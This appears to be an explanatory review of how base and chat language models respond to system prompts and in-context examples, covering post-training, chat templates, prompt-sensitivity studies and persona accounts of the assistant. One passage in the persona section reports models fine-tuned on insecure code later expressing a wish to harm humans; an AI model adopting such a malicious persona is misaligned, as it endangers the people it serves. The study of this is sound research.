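# How instruction-tuned language models respond to system prompts and in-context examples

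## Base models, chat models and the two kinds of prompt

A language model is a neural network that takes some text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. A program can write a story, a proof or an answer to a question by repeatedly drawing from those probabilities. Developers train such a model in two phases. The first produces a *base model*, which only continues text. The second, *post-training*, turns the base model into a *chat model*, also called an instruction-tuned model, which answers requests as an assistant would. Products such as ChatGPT and Claude use chat models.

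People steer both kinds of model mainly through the prompt, the text a model receives before it writes. A *system prompt* comes before the conversation, usually from a product's developer, and sets the assistant's role, rules or style ("You work for a bank's help desk; reply in French"). *In-context examples*, or demonstrations, are sample inputs and outputs that show the model a task instead of describing it. Both can change the output a great deal without changing the model's weights, the numbers set by training. Researchers call such a change *in-context learning*. Base models and chat models react differently to both system prompts and examples, and a common claim is that chat models are more sensitive to them.

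### Predicting the next token

A model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Write c for the context (everything in the prompt) and y₁, y₂, …, yₙ for the tokens of an output y. The probability of the whole output is then a product of single predictions:

p(y | c) = p(y₁ | c) × p(y₂ | c, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | c, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The network predicts one token at a time, and each token it produces is added to the context for the next. Pretraining adjusts the weights so that the network assigns high probability to the tokens that actually come next in books, web pages and code. This requires more than a knowledge of grammar. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a page that contains "What is 347 × 28?" and the first lines of a worked solution. To continue it correctly, a model needs some grasp of long multiplication.

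A prompt affects the output only through the context c. If c contains only a question, a base model gives some probability to the answer, but also some to a second question, a row of multiple-choice options or a complaint from a forum user, because all of these follow questions on the web. Researchers who want answers from a base model therefore tend to supply examples. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), which follows two model families through post-training, describes base models as unstable when they answer questions directly, so it puts three worked examples before each question. It uses two versions of the examples, one with their lists and emphasis intact and one with these removed, because examples influence the formatting of an answer as well as its content.

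Prompting without examples is called *zero-shot*, and prompting with some is called *few-shot*. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) recounts that models once needed few-shot prompts to translate, summarise or classify reliably. Post-training removed much of that need, and chat models given no examples came to outperform base models given several.

### What post-training adds

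Post-training usually starts with *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT). The model trains on pairs of a request x and a good response y, with the same next-token objective as before. By convention, as *Broken Tokens?* (2025) explains, only the response counts towards the loss:

L(θ) = − Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The model reads the request but isn't trained to write requests, so updating its weights, θ, mainly trains it to write an assistant's responses.

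In *preference optimisation*, commonly direct preference optimisation (DPO), each training item is a request with two responses, one better than the other. Training raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, measured against a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own responses instead of being given reference responses, and training makes high-scoring ones more probable. The score may come from a second network that imitates human judgements, or from a program that checks a mathematical answer or runs tests on code.

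Language models train on far more data in pretraining than in the later stages that turn them into chat models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. The family's base models were trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion more in a "midtraining" stage, and then on 50 or 100 billion tokens of long documents. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter chat version was trained on about 2.2 million SFT examples and 260,000 preference pairs before reinforcement learning.

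Developers also differ in which stages they run and in what order. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists open models with a saved copy from each stage. OLMo 2 was trained with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. For Apertus 1.5, reinforcement learning came before DPO, and there was a final alignment stage. One branch of Olmo 3 was trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without SFT. Because several recipes can produce a "chat model", a finding about one recipe may not hold for another.

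The term "base model" is also used loosely. Strictly, it means a model trained only on ordinary text, but Olmo 3's midtraining data deliberately includes instructions with answers and written-out reasoning. Ettinger and colleagues tested a midtraining mix with and without this material, holding the number of tokens constant. The average score on their base-model benchmarks was 50.7 with it and 48.8 without, and scores rose in every category. Comparing Olmo 3's base and chat versions therefore measures only part of the effect of instruction data, because the base version has already been trained on some.

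### One question written three ways

Before a chat model can process a conversation, software has to flatten it into a single string of tokens, following a rule called the *chat template*. The template typically adds special tokens that mark where each turn starts and ends and whose turn it is. The table shows one question as three strings, the last two in the layout of Meta's Llama 3 models. The descriptions in italics stand for special tokens.

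| Form | The full string, in order |
|---|---|
| Plain text, for a base model | *start of text* · Question: What is the capital of Peru? Answer: |
| Chat template with a system prompt | *start of text* · *system header* · Answer geography questions in one word. · *end of turn* · *user header* · What is the capital of Peru? · *end of turn* · *assistant header* |
| Chat template with three in-context examples | *start of text* · *user header* · What is the capital of France? · *end of turn* · *assistant header* · Paris · *end of turn* · *user header* · What is the capital of Japan? · *end of turn* · *assistant header* · Tokyo · *end of turn* · *user header* · What is the capital of Kenya? · *end of turn* · *assistant header* · Nairobi · *end of turn* · *user header* · What is the capital of Peru? · *end of turn* · *assistant header* |

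Each header consists of two special tokens with the name of the role between them. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, a prompt may hold one system message and several alternating turns, and it always ends with the assistant header. In post-training, the text after an assistant header was always an assistant's reply, so a reply is by far the most probable continuation. The base model's only cue is the word "Answer:". It will probably produce "Lima", and may then continue with a question about Chile, as a quiz would.

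In all three cases the model receives one sequence and extends it. Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* calls this the critical insight for understanding chat models. The system prompt is part of that sequence, not a separate input. The model gives it priority over the rest because it was trained to imitate responses that followed system prompts, or rewarded for producing them.

The special tokens likewise have no effect until the model is trained to use them. According to the documentation of PyTorch, a software library for neural networks, the extra special tokens in the Llama 3 base model are untrained. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) states that the vectors representing the Laguna models' chat tokens kept their random initial values until midtraining. When the larger of the two models was first trained on these tokens, the mismatch between their vectors and those of ordinary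 tokens destabilised training. To remedy this, the developers initialised each new vector as the average of the vectors for the pieces of the token's name, then froze most of the network for 100 steps while the new vectors adjusted.

In a more direct test, Ettinger and colleagues trained copies of a base model on the same instruction data with and without special chat tokens. With the tokens, the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 49.43 to 0. With a chat template written in ordinary text, it was 46.02. The model trained with the tokens had started to emit them in its answers, which mostly broke the program that extracts the answers, so the zero doesn't mean that the model had forgotten arithmetic. The team removed the template from the midtraining data and introduced the tokens during SFT instead.

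Ordinary words can mark turns in place of special tokens if training uses them consistently. *Know When To Fold 'Em* (2026) lists the templates of five chat models, one of which, DeepSeek-7B-Chat, uses the plain labels "User" and "Assistant". In *Broken Tokens?*, a one-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned with "Question" and "Answer" labels kept the robustness to oddly split words that a chat template had given it. With no labels, the fine-tuned model wrote gibberish, and its spelling score dropped from 0.786 to 0.0698. This is only one small model, but the result is consistent with the other evidence that a model needs some learned sign of where the request stops and the answer starts.

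*DUET* (2026) notes that the Qwen3 base models come with a chat template in their software, so a researcher can give them a formatted conversation without getting an error. This can mislead researchers, because the template doesn't indicate how much chat-formatted text the models were trained on. Ettinger and colleagues point out that the developers of leading open-weight models such as Qwen3 don't disclose the models' pretraining data.

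In-context examples don't have to be earlier turns, as they are in the table. The same three capitals could go in the system prompt, or in a single user message above the real question. lm-evaluation-harness, a program for running benchmarks, offers both the multi-turn layout and the single message, with a separate option for a system instruction. In the multi-turn layout, the examples appear as the assistant's own earlier replies, although no model wrote "Paris", "Tokyo" or "Nairobi" and nothing in the string marks those turns as invented. Examples inside a user message appear as material from the user instead. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) isolates this difference by keeping a passage identical to the byte and changing only the role tag around it.

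The set of roles also varies between models. XTuner's *Chat Template Description* explains that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss splits the usual system prompt in two. The system message holds the reasoning effort, the built-in tools and facts such as the model's knowledge cutoff, and a new developer message holds the rest. What most people call the system prompt therefore goes in the developer message, as the instruction "Always respond in riddles" does in OpenAI's sample code.

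### How the assistant began as a prompt

Chat models grew out of an experiment in prompting. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell and colleagues (2021) wanted to make a helpful, honest and harmless assistant but had only base models to work with. They wrote fourteen sample conversations between a person and an obliging AI, about 4,600 words in all, and placed them before the user's question. The base model continued the pattern with no change to its weights, because the prompt made a helpful reply the most likely continuation. The conversations served as both kinds of prompt, since they gave worked examples and also established who was speaking.

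The drawback was that every query had to carry those 4,600 words. Askell and colleagues therefore trained the effect of the prompt into the weights, a step they named *context distillation*. Let C be the fixed prompt, p₀ the original model and X a text from a large corpus. The new model p_θ sees X without C, and training minimises

L(θ) = D_KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

The right-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is zero only when the two agree. At each position t in X, it compares the two models' predictions for every token v in the vocabulary:

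Σᵥ p₀(v | C, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) × log [ p₀(v | C, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) / p_θ(v | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) ]

The original model, given the prompt, acts as a fixed teacher, and the new model learns to make the same predictions without the prompt.

Askell and colleagues use a counting example to explain why they didn't simply fine-tune on the fourteen conversations. If a prompt counts upwards from one, a model with that prompt in context will predict the next number. A model fine-tuned on the prompt will instead learn that texts tend to count upwards from one, and will start doing so itself. Fine-tuning makes the prompt's text more probable, whereas distillation trains the model to respond as if it had already read the prompt. In their evaluations, the distilled model did about as well as the prompted one.

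Training on human feedback soon proved stronger than prompting alone. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) introduced InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 made in three steps: supervised fine-tuning, training a reward model on human preferences, and reinforcement learning against that reward model. Raters preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and the InstructGPT models also beat a version of GPT-3 that was given a helpful prompt. Researchers continued to study prompted assistants. *In-Context Alignment* (2023) showed that the base version of Llama 2 could act as a chat assistant without fine-tuning. The method retrieved the most relevant of 9,716 sample requests, each with a response from GPT-3.5, and filled up to 3,000 tokens of context with them. Marks and colleagues see continuity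 between prompting and post-training, because in their persona selection model, post-training refines one of the many characters that a base model can already write.

If post-training produces some of the behavior that once required a long prompt, a new prompt could affect a chat model more than a base model, because the chat model has been trained to follow instructions, or less, because its default behavior as an assistant is now so firmly established. This raises three questions. Are chat models more sensitive to system prompts and examples than base models, and on which measures? By what mechanisms do a few lines of text change the output of each kind of model? And how much of the apparent response to a prompt is recall? A model that answers "Lima" after three example capitals may have inferred the task from them, or it may have had the answer stored in its weights and needed no examples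 to produce it.

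## Whether chat models really are more sensitive to prompts

The claim that chat models are more sensitive to prompts than base models can mean at least three things. A product developer may mean that a trivial change, such as a typo or a different layout, alters the answer. A researcher who studies in-context learning may mean that accuracy rises a lot when the prompt contains examples. Someone who writes system prompts may mean that one small rule changes the whole character of a reply.

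Each kind of sensitivity has to be measured separately. For rewording, researchers compare a model's responses to several wordings of the same request, and less change is better. For in-context examples, they subtract accuracy with no examples from accuracy with k examples (Aₖ − A₀), and a large gain is usually welcome. For a small rule, they rate the quality of answers with and without the rule and look for losses that the rule didn't require. A model can do well on one measure and badly on another, and comparisons of base and chat models give different results depending on the measure.

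### Rewording the same request

Accuracy is a poor guide to how much rewording affects a model. A model that gives the same wrong answer to every version of a question is stable, and one that gives a different wrong answer each time isn't, but both score zero. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, therefore proposed an index that compares probabilities and takes no account of correctness. Take N prompts x₁, …, x_N with the same meaning. Let yⱼ be the model's response to xⱼ, and Lⱼ the number of tokens in that response. The index for this set of prompts is

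ψ = 1/(N(N − 1)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ (1/Lⱼ) × | log [ P(yⱼ | xᵢ) / P(yⱼ | xⱼ) ] |

Each term shows how much the probability of a response changes when another version of the prompt replaces the one that produced it. Dividing by Lⱼ makes long and short responses comparable. A model's POSIX score is the average of ψ over all the prompt sets in a dataset. A score of zero would mean that rewording had no effect.

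Suppose the prompts "What is the capital of Peru?" and "Name Peru's capital" both produce the one-token answer "Lima", with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6. The two terms are |ln(0.6/0.9)| = |ln(0.9/0.6)| = 0.405, so their average, ψ, is also 0.405. It is above zero even though the answer is the same. Now suppose the first prompt still produces "Lima" with probability 0.9 and gives "Cusco" only 0.02, while the second produces "Cusco" with probability 0.5 and gives "Lima" 0.3. The terms become |ln(0.3/0.9)| = 1.099 and |ln(0.02/0.5)| = 3.219, and ψ rises to 2.159.

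Chatterjee and colleagues applied the index to four pairs of base and chat models, all now several generations old. They used MMLU, a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from 57 fields, and 5,000 open-ended requests from the Alpaca dataset. For each prompt they made 20 versions with spelling errors, 20 with a different template (the layout and labels around the question) and 20 paraphrases. The table gives the scores without in-context examples, with the base model's score first and the chat model's second.

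| Model pair | MMLU, new template | MMLU, paraphrase | Alpaca, new template | Alpaca, paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.120 → 0.809 | 0.160 → 0.135 | 0.202 → 0.164 | 0.252 → 0.660 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.106 → 1.048 | 0.110 → 0.134 | 0.150 → 0.150 | 0.249 → 0.413 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.222 → 1.464 | 0.108 → 0.126 | 0.217 → 0.124 | 0.242 → 0.296 |
| OLMo 7B | 1.672 → 1.499 | 0.189 → 0.831 | 0.369 → 0.192 | 0.281 → 0.633 |

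Changing the template mostly affected the chat models less than their base versions. Paraphrasing open-ended requests affected all four chat models more, as did adding spelling errors to them. The evidence from MMLU is weaker. For both spelling errors and paraphrases, three of the four chat models had higher sensitivity scores than their base versions, but some of the gaps are tiny. For example, the two Llama 3 models differed by 0.001 with spelling errors.

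Some of the higher scores on open-ended requests may reflect confidence more than instability. Two models might both switch to a different wording when the prompt changes. If the first gives its chosen wording a probability of 0.4 and the alternative 0.2, each term in the index is ln 2, or 0.69. If the second gives them 0.9 and 0.05, each term is ln 18, or 2.89. A reader would see the same switch, but the second model's index is about four times as high. Post-training that concentrates probability on one phrasing can therefore raise a model's POSIX score even if its answers vary no more than before.

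How a model is tuned also matters. Chatterjee and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 2 and Mistral base models only on FLAN, a collection of instruction tasks with many multiple-choice questions and many templates. On MMLU, sensitivity to templates fell to 0.229 for Llama 2 and 0.668 for Mistral, far below both the base and the official chat versions. On paraphrased Alpaca requests, the FLAN versions had sensitivities of 0.267 and 0.278, slightly above the base models, whereas the official Llama 2 chat model's was 0.660. The researchers attribute the first result to training on varied layouts, which is plausible, but they didn't test this by removing that variety from the data.

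### Changes that the answer doesn't show

A newer and much larger comparison favours chat models. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, looked at how combinations of words in a question push a model towards the correct answer. Let v be the log-odds of the correct answer, log[p/(1 − p)]. The researchers hide some of the words, compute v again, and repeat this for every possible combination of hidden words. The *interaction* between two words is the part of their joint effect that neither has alone:

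I(green, hand) = v(both) − v(green only) − v(hand only) + v(neither)

In "He is a green hand", this captures the meaning "beginner", which depends on both words. The general formula for a set of words S adds and subtracts v over all subsets S′ of S, with alternating signs:

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |S′|) × v(S′)

Qin and colleagues then change the template slightly and compare each strong interaction before (I) and after (I′), dividing |I − I′| by the average of |I| and |I′|. The result is 0 if the interaction stayed the same and 2 if it reversed its sign. In one question, the model has to pick which of four animals does not lay eggs. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" moved the interaction of "lay" and "eggs" only from 0.6242 to 0.6076, a difference of about 0.03 on this scale. The interaction of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" went from 0.5175 to −0.0594, a difference of 2, the maximum, and the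 model's answer changed from right to wrong. A model's sensitivity score is the average of these differences over all strong interactions, questions and pairs of templates.

They scored 50 open models on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, using five templates that differed in capitalization and punctuation. The scores ranged from 1.268 to 1.752. Of the 15 chat models whose base versions were also in the sample, 14 scored lower than their base versions. The score fell from 1.655 to 1.473 for Llama 3 8B, and from 1.578 to 1.368 for Qwen2 7B. OLMoE was the exception, at 1.711 for the base model and 1.723 for the chat model. Those two scores are so close that their order changes when the threshold for a "strong" interaction moves from 0.10 to 0.15, but most of the other gaps are wide enough that such choices don't reverse them.

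Other internal measures give different results. Qin and colleagues also compared the models' final-layer activations, the lists of numbers from which a model computes its next token, before and after a template change. By cosine similarity, which compares the direction of two such lists, the base model's activations changed less in 8 of the 15 pairs. By the distance between the lists, the chat model's changed less in 9. The researchers consider both measures too coarse, because a large shift in activations may not change the answer and a small one may. This is a reasonable defence of their score, which correlates with how consistently a model gives the same answer across templates. But a score based on the log-odds of the correct answer can't capture everything a user would notice about a long reply.

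The two studies conflict most directly on paraphrases. Qin and colleagues repeated their test with paraphrased and reordered wording on Dolly-15k, a set of open-ended instructions, and again found chat models less sensitive than base models. Chatterjee and colleagues found chat models more sensitive to paraphrased Alpaca requests. The studies used different datasets and measured different things. POSIX measures the probability of the exact 30 tokens that a model wrote, so a change in the reply's wording affects it. The interaction score measures how the words of the request support a target token. A chat model could understand two paraphrases the same way but word its replies differently, in which case both findings would be correct.

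Both studies found that the first in-context example reduces sensitivity to rewording more than later ones do. In the POSIX experiments on MMLU, one example cut the template score of the Mistral base model from 1.222 to 0.200 and that of the Llama 2 chat model from 0.809 to 0.357. The Mistral chat model's score fell only slightly, from 1.464 to 1.387. Without examples, the Llama 2 chat model was less sensitive to paraphrases than its base version (0.135 against 0.160), but with one example it was more sensitive (0.064 against 0.035).

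Qin and colleagues saw a large drop after adding one example in most of the models they tested. However, their prompts with examples also open with an instruction to choose the best answer and give only its letter. The printed zero-shot templates lack this instruction, so it may have caused some of the drop.

### Accuracy gained from examples

Besides reducing sensitivity to layout, examples can raise accuracy, and one study reports that chat models depend on them more. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) compared eight base models, from 0.6 billion to a trillion parameters, with their chat versions. All the models wrote out their reasoning before answering. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, the base version of Llama 3 70B scored 90.8% without examples and 95.4% with eight, a gain of less than 5 percentage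 points. The chat version rose from about 58% to 91.5%, a gain of about 33 points. The pattern was the same for Kimi-K2, the largest model, whose chat version gained about 28 points while its base version lost 1.

A base model that starts at 90.8% can gain at most 9.2 points, so comparing raw gains favours whichever model started lower. One correction is to divide the gain by the largest gain possible, (Aₖ − A₀)/(100 − A₀). By this measure, the examples removed about half of the Llama base model's failures and about 80% of the chat model's. The chat model still responded more, but the two models differ much less than in raw gains, which were 33 points for the chat model and 5 for the base model.

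How the researchers counted a success matters even more. All their main results, on every benchmark, are *pass@20* scores: the model makes 20 attempts at a problem and gets credit if at least one is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of credit is

1 − (1 − p)²⁰

A model with a 10% chance of solving each problem would have a pass@20 of 88%. A model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest would have a higher ordinary accuracy, 50% rather than 10%, but a pass@20 of only 50%. Pass@20 therefore favours a model whose attempts vary, and is a poor guide to what a user would get from a single reply.

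Munjal and colleagues also generated the 20 attempts differently for base and chat models. For base models, they started each attempt with a different likely first token and then always took the most probable next one. For chat models, they used ordinary random sampling. Forcing the first tokens to differ guarantees some variety, while a chat model sampled at random may begin nearly every attempt with the same phrase. The researchers wanted to see whether base models could compete when paired with a stronger sampling strategy, and they left testing that strategy on chat models to future work. Their results show that large base models can often reach a correct answer without examples, but not how much of the 33-point gap between the two Llama models is due to post-training.

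Nor did examples always help the base models. Munjal and colleagues write that base models also improve with examples, but on GSM8K four of the eight got worse:

| Base model | GSM8K, no examples → examples | MedCalc, no examples → examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 86.5 → 83.3 | 42.7 → 52.1 |
| SmolLM 3B | 86.5 → 93.3 | 61.9 → 44.8 |
| Llama 3 3B | 56.7 → 73.9 | 62.1 → 46.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 97.7 → 93.0 | 52.1 → 72.4 |
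| Qwen3 14B | 97.7 → 96.2 | 70.1 → 79.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 90.8 → 95.4 | 51.7 → 61.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96.6 → 97.1 | 63.0 → 79.0 |
| Kimi-K2 | 98.9 → 97.9 | 76.2 → 89.4 |

The four models whose scores fell on GSM8K had all started above 86%, and three of them above 97%, where there was little left to gain. MedCalc, a set of clinical calculations, left more room for improvement, and six of the base models gained between 9 and 20 points. So the finding that base models rely less on examples holds on GSM8K but not in general.

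The two large declines on MedCalc are doubtful. Munjal and colleagues report zero-shot scores for the SmolLM and Llama 3B base models that are identical to two decimal places in six of the benchmark's seven categories. Two different models are unlikely to match so closely, and an error in the table would explain it. If one or both rows are wrong, the declines calculated from them may be wrong too.

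But base models gained more from examples than chat models did in *FewMMBench* (2026), a benchmark that combines images and text. This is compatible with the earlier result if chat models can already respond appropriately to most of the image tasks without examples, because examples would then help them less.

### A small ban, a much poorer answer

The strongest evidence for the common claim that chat models are more sensitive to prompts comes from instructions that ought to make little difference. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) took 40 questions such as "Explain gradient descent in simple terms" and added one short rule to each. The eight rules included bans on commas, colons, bullet points and the word "the". A second language model, GPT-4o, then rated the answers with and without the rule side by side for *comprehensiveness*, meaning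 how thoroughly each covered the topic, with details and examples.

Across seven chat models, the average rating fell by between 17% (Mistral 7B) and 48% (Qwen2.5 7B). Llama 3.3 70B lost 35%, more than the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, which lost 26%. The three base models changed by +7% (Qwen), −8% (Llama) and −11% (Mistral). GPT-4o preferred the unrestricted answer in 78 to 100% of comparisons for the chat models, but only in 45 to 59% for the base models, which is close to chance.

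These percentages refer to ratings of content, not to accuracy. Llama's answers without commas were 57% shorter (297 tokens instead of 685), and a judge might simply prefer long answers. To check this, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues had GPT-4o list the factual claims in a sample of unrestricted answers and look for each one in the restricted answers, which contained about half of them. Ten people with graduate training in science or engineering, who didn't know which answer was which, also rated the restricted answers less comprehensive, by 17% for Mistral, 27% for Llama and 47% for Qwen.

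The measured drop in quality depends on whether the judge sees both answers together. When a judge model rated Llama's answers one at a time, the average drop was 3.5%, against 23.4% when the same model compared them in pairs. A short answer can look satisfactory to a judge that hasn't seen what it left out. Tests that score each reply separately may therefore miss most of this effect.

The chat models still had the knowledge and most of the skill to write good answers under the rules. In a smaller test, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues let the models answer freely and then asked them to rewrite the answer without commas or without "the". Llama's rewritten answers kept 96% of the original length, compared with 49% when the rule came with the question. The figures were 91% and 52% for Mistral, and 59% and 13% for Qwen. A rule that comes with the question seems to make the model choose a short,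 plain answer from the start. Even an instruction not to open with a phrase such as "Certainly!" cut Qwen's average answer from 448 words to 113, although it restricted nothing after the opening.

The figures for the base models are harder to interpret. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning creates the fragility, but a base model's results might also have changed little because it ignored the rule. They report that the chat versions of Llama and Qwen obeyed the rules in about 94% and 96% of answers, but give no such figures for the base versions. If a base model kept using commas, its two answers would be little more than two samples from the same distribution, and a judge would prefer each about half the time.

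The averages also hide large changes in both directions. The Qwen base model's rating rose by 28% under a joint ban on commas and lists, which may have made a rambling text better organized. Under the ban on "the", the Llama base model's rating fell by 23%, almost the same as the chat version's 24%, and the Mistral base model's fell by 24%, more than the chat version's 20%.

Base models also had less quality to lose. Their unrestricted answers scored between 5.8 and 6.4 out of 10, compared with 8.3 to 9.0 for the corresponding chat models. After the bans, the Llama and Mistral chat models still averaged 6.6 and 6.8, while the Qwen chat model fell to 4.7. Judges scored answers within separate pairs, so comparisons across models are only approximate. They suggest that a chat model can be more fragile than its base version and still give the better answer, as with Llama and Mistral but not Qwen.

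### Finding a fair prompt for a base model

All of these comparisons between base and chat models require choosing a prompt format for each model. Giving both the same plain text keeps the wording constant but removes the turn markers that were present throughout the chat model's post-training. Giving both a chat template adds special tokens that may be meaningless to the base model. If each model gets the format that suits it, an observed difference in sensitivity could come from either the prompts or the models.

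The multiple-choice tests probably come closest to a fair comparison. The templates that Qin and colleagues print are plain text and end in "Answer:", which strongly cues a base model to produce a letter. They contain no turn markers, which if anything puts the chat models at a disadvantage, yet those models were steadier. An open-ended question followed by "Do not use any commas in your response" makes a less fair comparison, because a chat model has learned to treat that sentence as an order, whereas a base model may continue with another question.

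Formatting can also distort results when answers are scored. On Math-500, a set of competition problems, Munjal and colleagues found that the Qwen3 14B base model beat its chat version by 10.8 points under one automatic grader but by only 0.8 under another. Both graders scored the same attempts but extracted answers from mathematical notation differently. A change in layout that doesn't affect the solution could therefore look like a change in ability.

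A better design would test both models in several formats, choose the best format for each on a separate set of questions, and only then reword the prompt or add examples. It would sample every model's answers in the same way, and report both how often each model followed instructions and how good its answers were. Such tests can cover only models whose developers publish the base version, which is why all the base models in these studies have open weights.

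### Which versions of the claim hold

The claim that chat models are generally more sensitive to prompts is false. For layout changes in multiple-choice questions, the evidence favours the reverse, since chat models were steadier in 14 of 15 pairs on one measure and in three of four on another. The first result covers several model families and a wide range of sizes, so it deserves more weight than the exceptions.

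A narrower version of the claim holds for open-ended requests. In all four pairs of models that Chatterjee and colleagues tested, typos and paraphrases changed the probability of the chat model's exact wording more than they changed the base model's. This doesn't show that the chat models understood the requests less consistently, and the interaction scores suggest that they understood them at least as consistently.

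Whether base or chat models gain more from in-context examples depends on the task and on how well each does without them. The largest gap, on GSM8K, is based on 20 attempts per problem and unequal sampling.

The claim that chat models are more sensitive to prompts has the best support for small instructions. A minor rule can make a chat model leave out much of the content of its answer, while the three base models lost far less on average. It is unclear whether base models cope better with such rules or mostly fail to follow them. In either case, the size of the change in chat models suggests that post-training gives them a strong default way of answering, and that a few words in the prompt can switch it off.

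## How the assistant becomes the default and what a system prompt does to it

Chat models have a strong default way of answering, and one explanation is that this default is a character. During pretraining, a model learns to write in many voices. Post-training makes one of them, that of a helpful AI assistant, the voice the model uses unless the prompt calls for another. A system prompt can then reinforce the assistant or replace it. A base model has learned many of the same voices but has no default, so it treats a system prompt as the opening of a document to continue.

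### One character among many

Marks and colleagues call this account the persona selection model. It starts with pretraining, which teaches a model to simulate the people, fictional characters and AI systems that appear in its training text. Each simulated character is a *persona*. In one of their example stories, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself. A plausible continuation depends on what both characters want and on what Linda doesn't know.

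Post-training refines how the model represents one persona, the Assistant, including its personality, preferences, beliefs and goals. Marks and colleagues use "the Assistant" for the character whose lines the model predicts, and "AI assistant" for the product that people use. They argue that the character's traits largely explain the product's behavior.

They do not claim that the idea is original. In 2022, Jacob Andreas and the pseudonymous writer janus both described language models as simulators of many characters, and Shanahan and colleagues developed the view in 2023. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) uses the newer version of the idea to make the testable prediction that we should be able to understand much of a chat model's behavior by studying its base model.

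Some of the evidence for the persona account comes from fine-tuning. Models trained to write insecure code in reply to simple coding requests have later expressed a wish to harm humans. On the persona account, training on a response makes the Assistant more like a character who would write it, and someone who secretly plants security flaws is probably malicious. If the requests in the training data explicitly ask for insecure code, the model doesn't become generally malicious, because writing insecure code on request isn't a sign of malice.

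One objection is that the theory could have explained the opposite result just as well. Many programmers write insecure code because they are careless or badly taught, so a model that stayed friendly after this training would also have fitted the theory. Marks and colleagues cite another experiment that is harder to reinterpret. Researchers trained a model to use archaic bird names, and it began to answer unrelated questions as if it were the 19th century, for example by stating that the United States has 38 states.

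Prompts seem to act on the same internal mechanisms as training. Marks and colleagues describe work that found directions in a model's activations for traits such as sycophancy. Training data, system prompts and in-context examples could all shift the activations along these directions.

### A system prompt as evidence about who is writing

A little probability theory makes the difference between base and chat models clearer. Suppose that the output y depends on which persona k is writing. Its probability in context c is then a weighted average over the personas:

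p(y | c) = Σₖ p(k | c) × p(y | c, k)

If a system prompt s arrives, Bayes' rule gives the new odds between two personas, a and b:

p(a | s) / p(b | s) = [p(a) / p(b)] × [p(s | a) / p(s | b)]

The first factor on the right is the prior, which post-training shifts towards the Assistant. The second is the strength of the evidence in the prompt. This is a simplified description of the behavior, not of what the network computes.

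In an invented example, a base model gives a 2% probability that the writer is a helpful assistant, and the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" is 50 times as likely to come before such an assistant's words as before anyone else's. The prompt changes the odds from 2:98 to 100:98, which raises the probability to about 51%. For a chat model that starts at 98%, the same prompt raises the probability only to 99.96%. The prompt should therefore change a base model's output far more than a chat model's.

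The same arithmetic underestimates the effect of a prompt that assigns a different role. If a chat model starts with odds of 1 to 999 for a pirate against the Assistant, evidence of the same strength raises the pirate's probability only to about 5%, yet chat models readily play pirates when asked. Post-training must therefore do more than make the Assistant the default. Either it makes such a prompt much stronger evidence, or it also teaches the model to obey role assignments.

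For a base model, a line such as "You work for a bank's help desk" could come from a training manual, a novel or a job advertisement. The line can still be useful. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) notes that base models adapt to plain instructions to some degree, for example by translating after "Translate English to French".

*How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) reports that post-training can make a model more responsive to personas overall but less responsive to a particular attribute. A persona that made an answer more or less likely before post-training usually still shifted it in the same direction afterwards.

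### Locating the assistant inside a model

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the default persona in the activations of the chat models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They used another language model to help write a list of 275 roles, including gamer, oracle and hive, and five system prompts for each. They paired every prompt with the same 240 questions, such as "How do you view people who take credit for others' work?", which gave 1,200 responses per role. For comparison, they recorded the default Assistant answering the same questions under four neutral system prompts, such as "Respond as yourself", and once with no system prompt.

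A judge model assessed how fully each response expressed the role. In full role-play, the tested model took on the role without mentioning that it was an AI. In partial role-play, it showed some of the role's traits but still identified as an AI. Lu and colleagues discarded responses that didn't express the role and kept the other two kinds separate. For each role and kind with enough responses, they averaged the activations in a middle layer over all response tokens to get a list of numbers called a *role vector*. Each model yielded between 377 and 463 role vectors.

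The researchers then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. Between 4 and 19 directions accounted for 70% of the variation among role vectors. The main direction was very similar in all three models, and the roles' positions along it had correlations above 0.92 between models. Roles such as bard, ghost and leviathan lay towards one end, and evaluator, reviewer and consultant towards the other.

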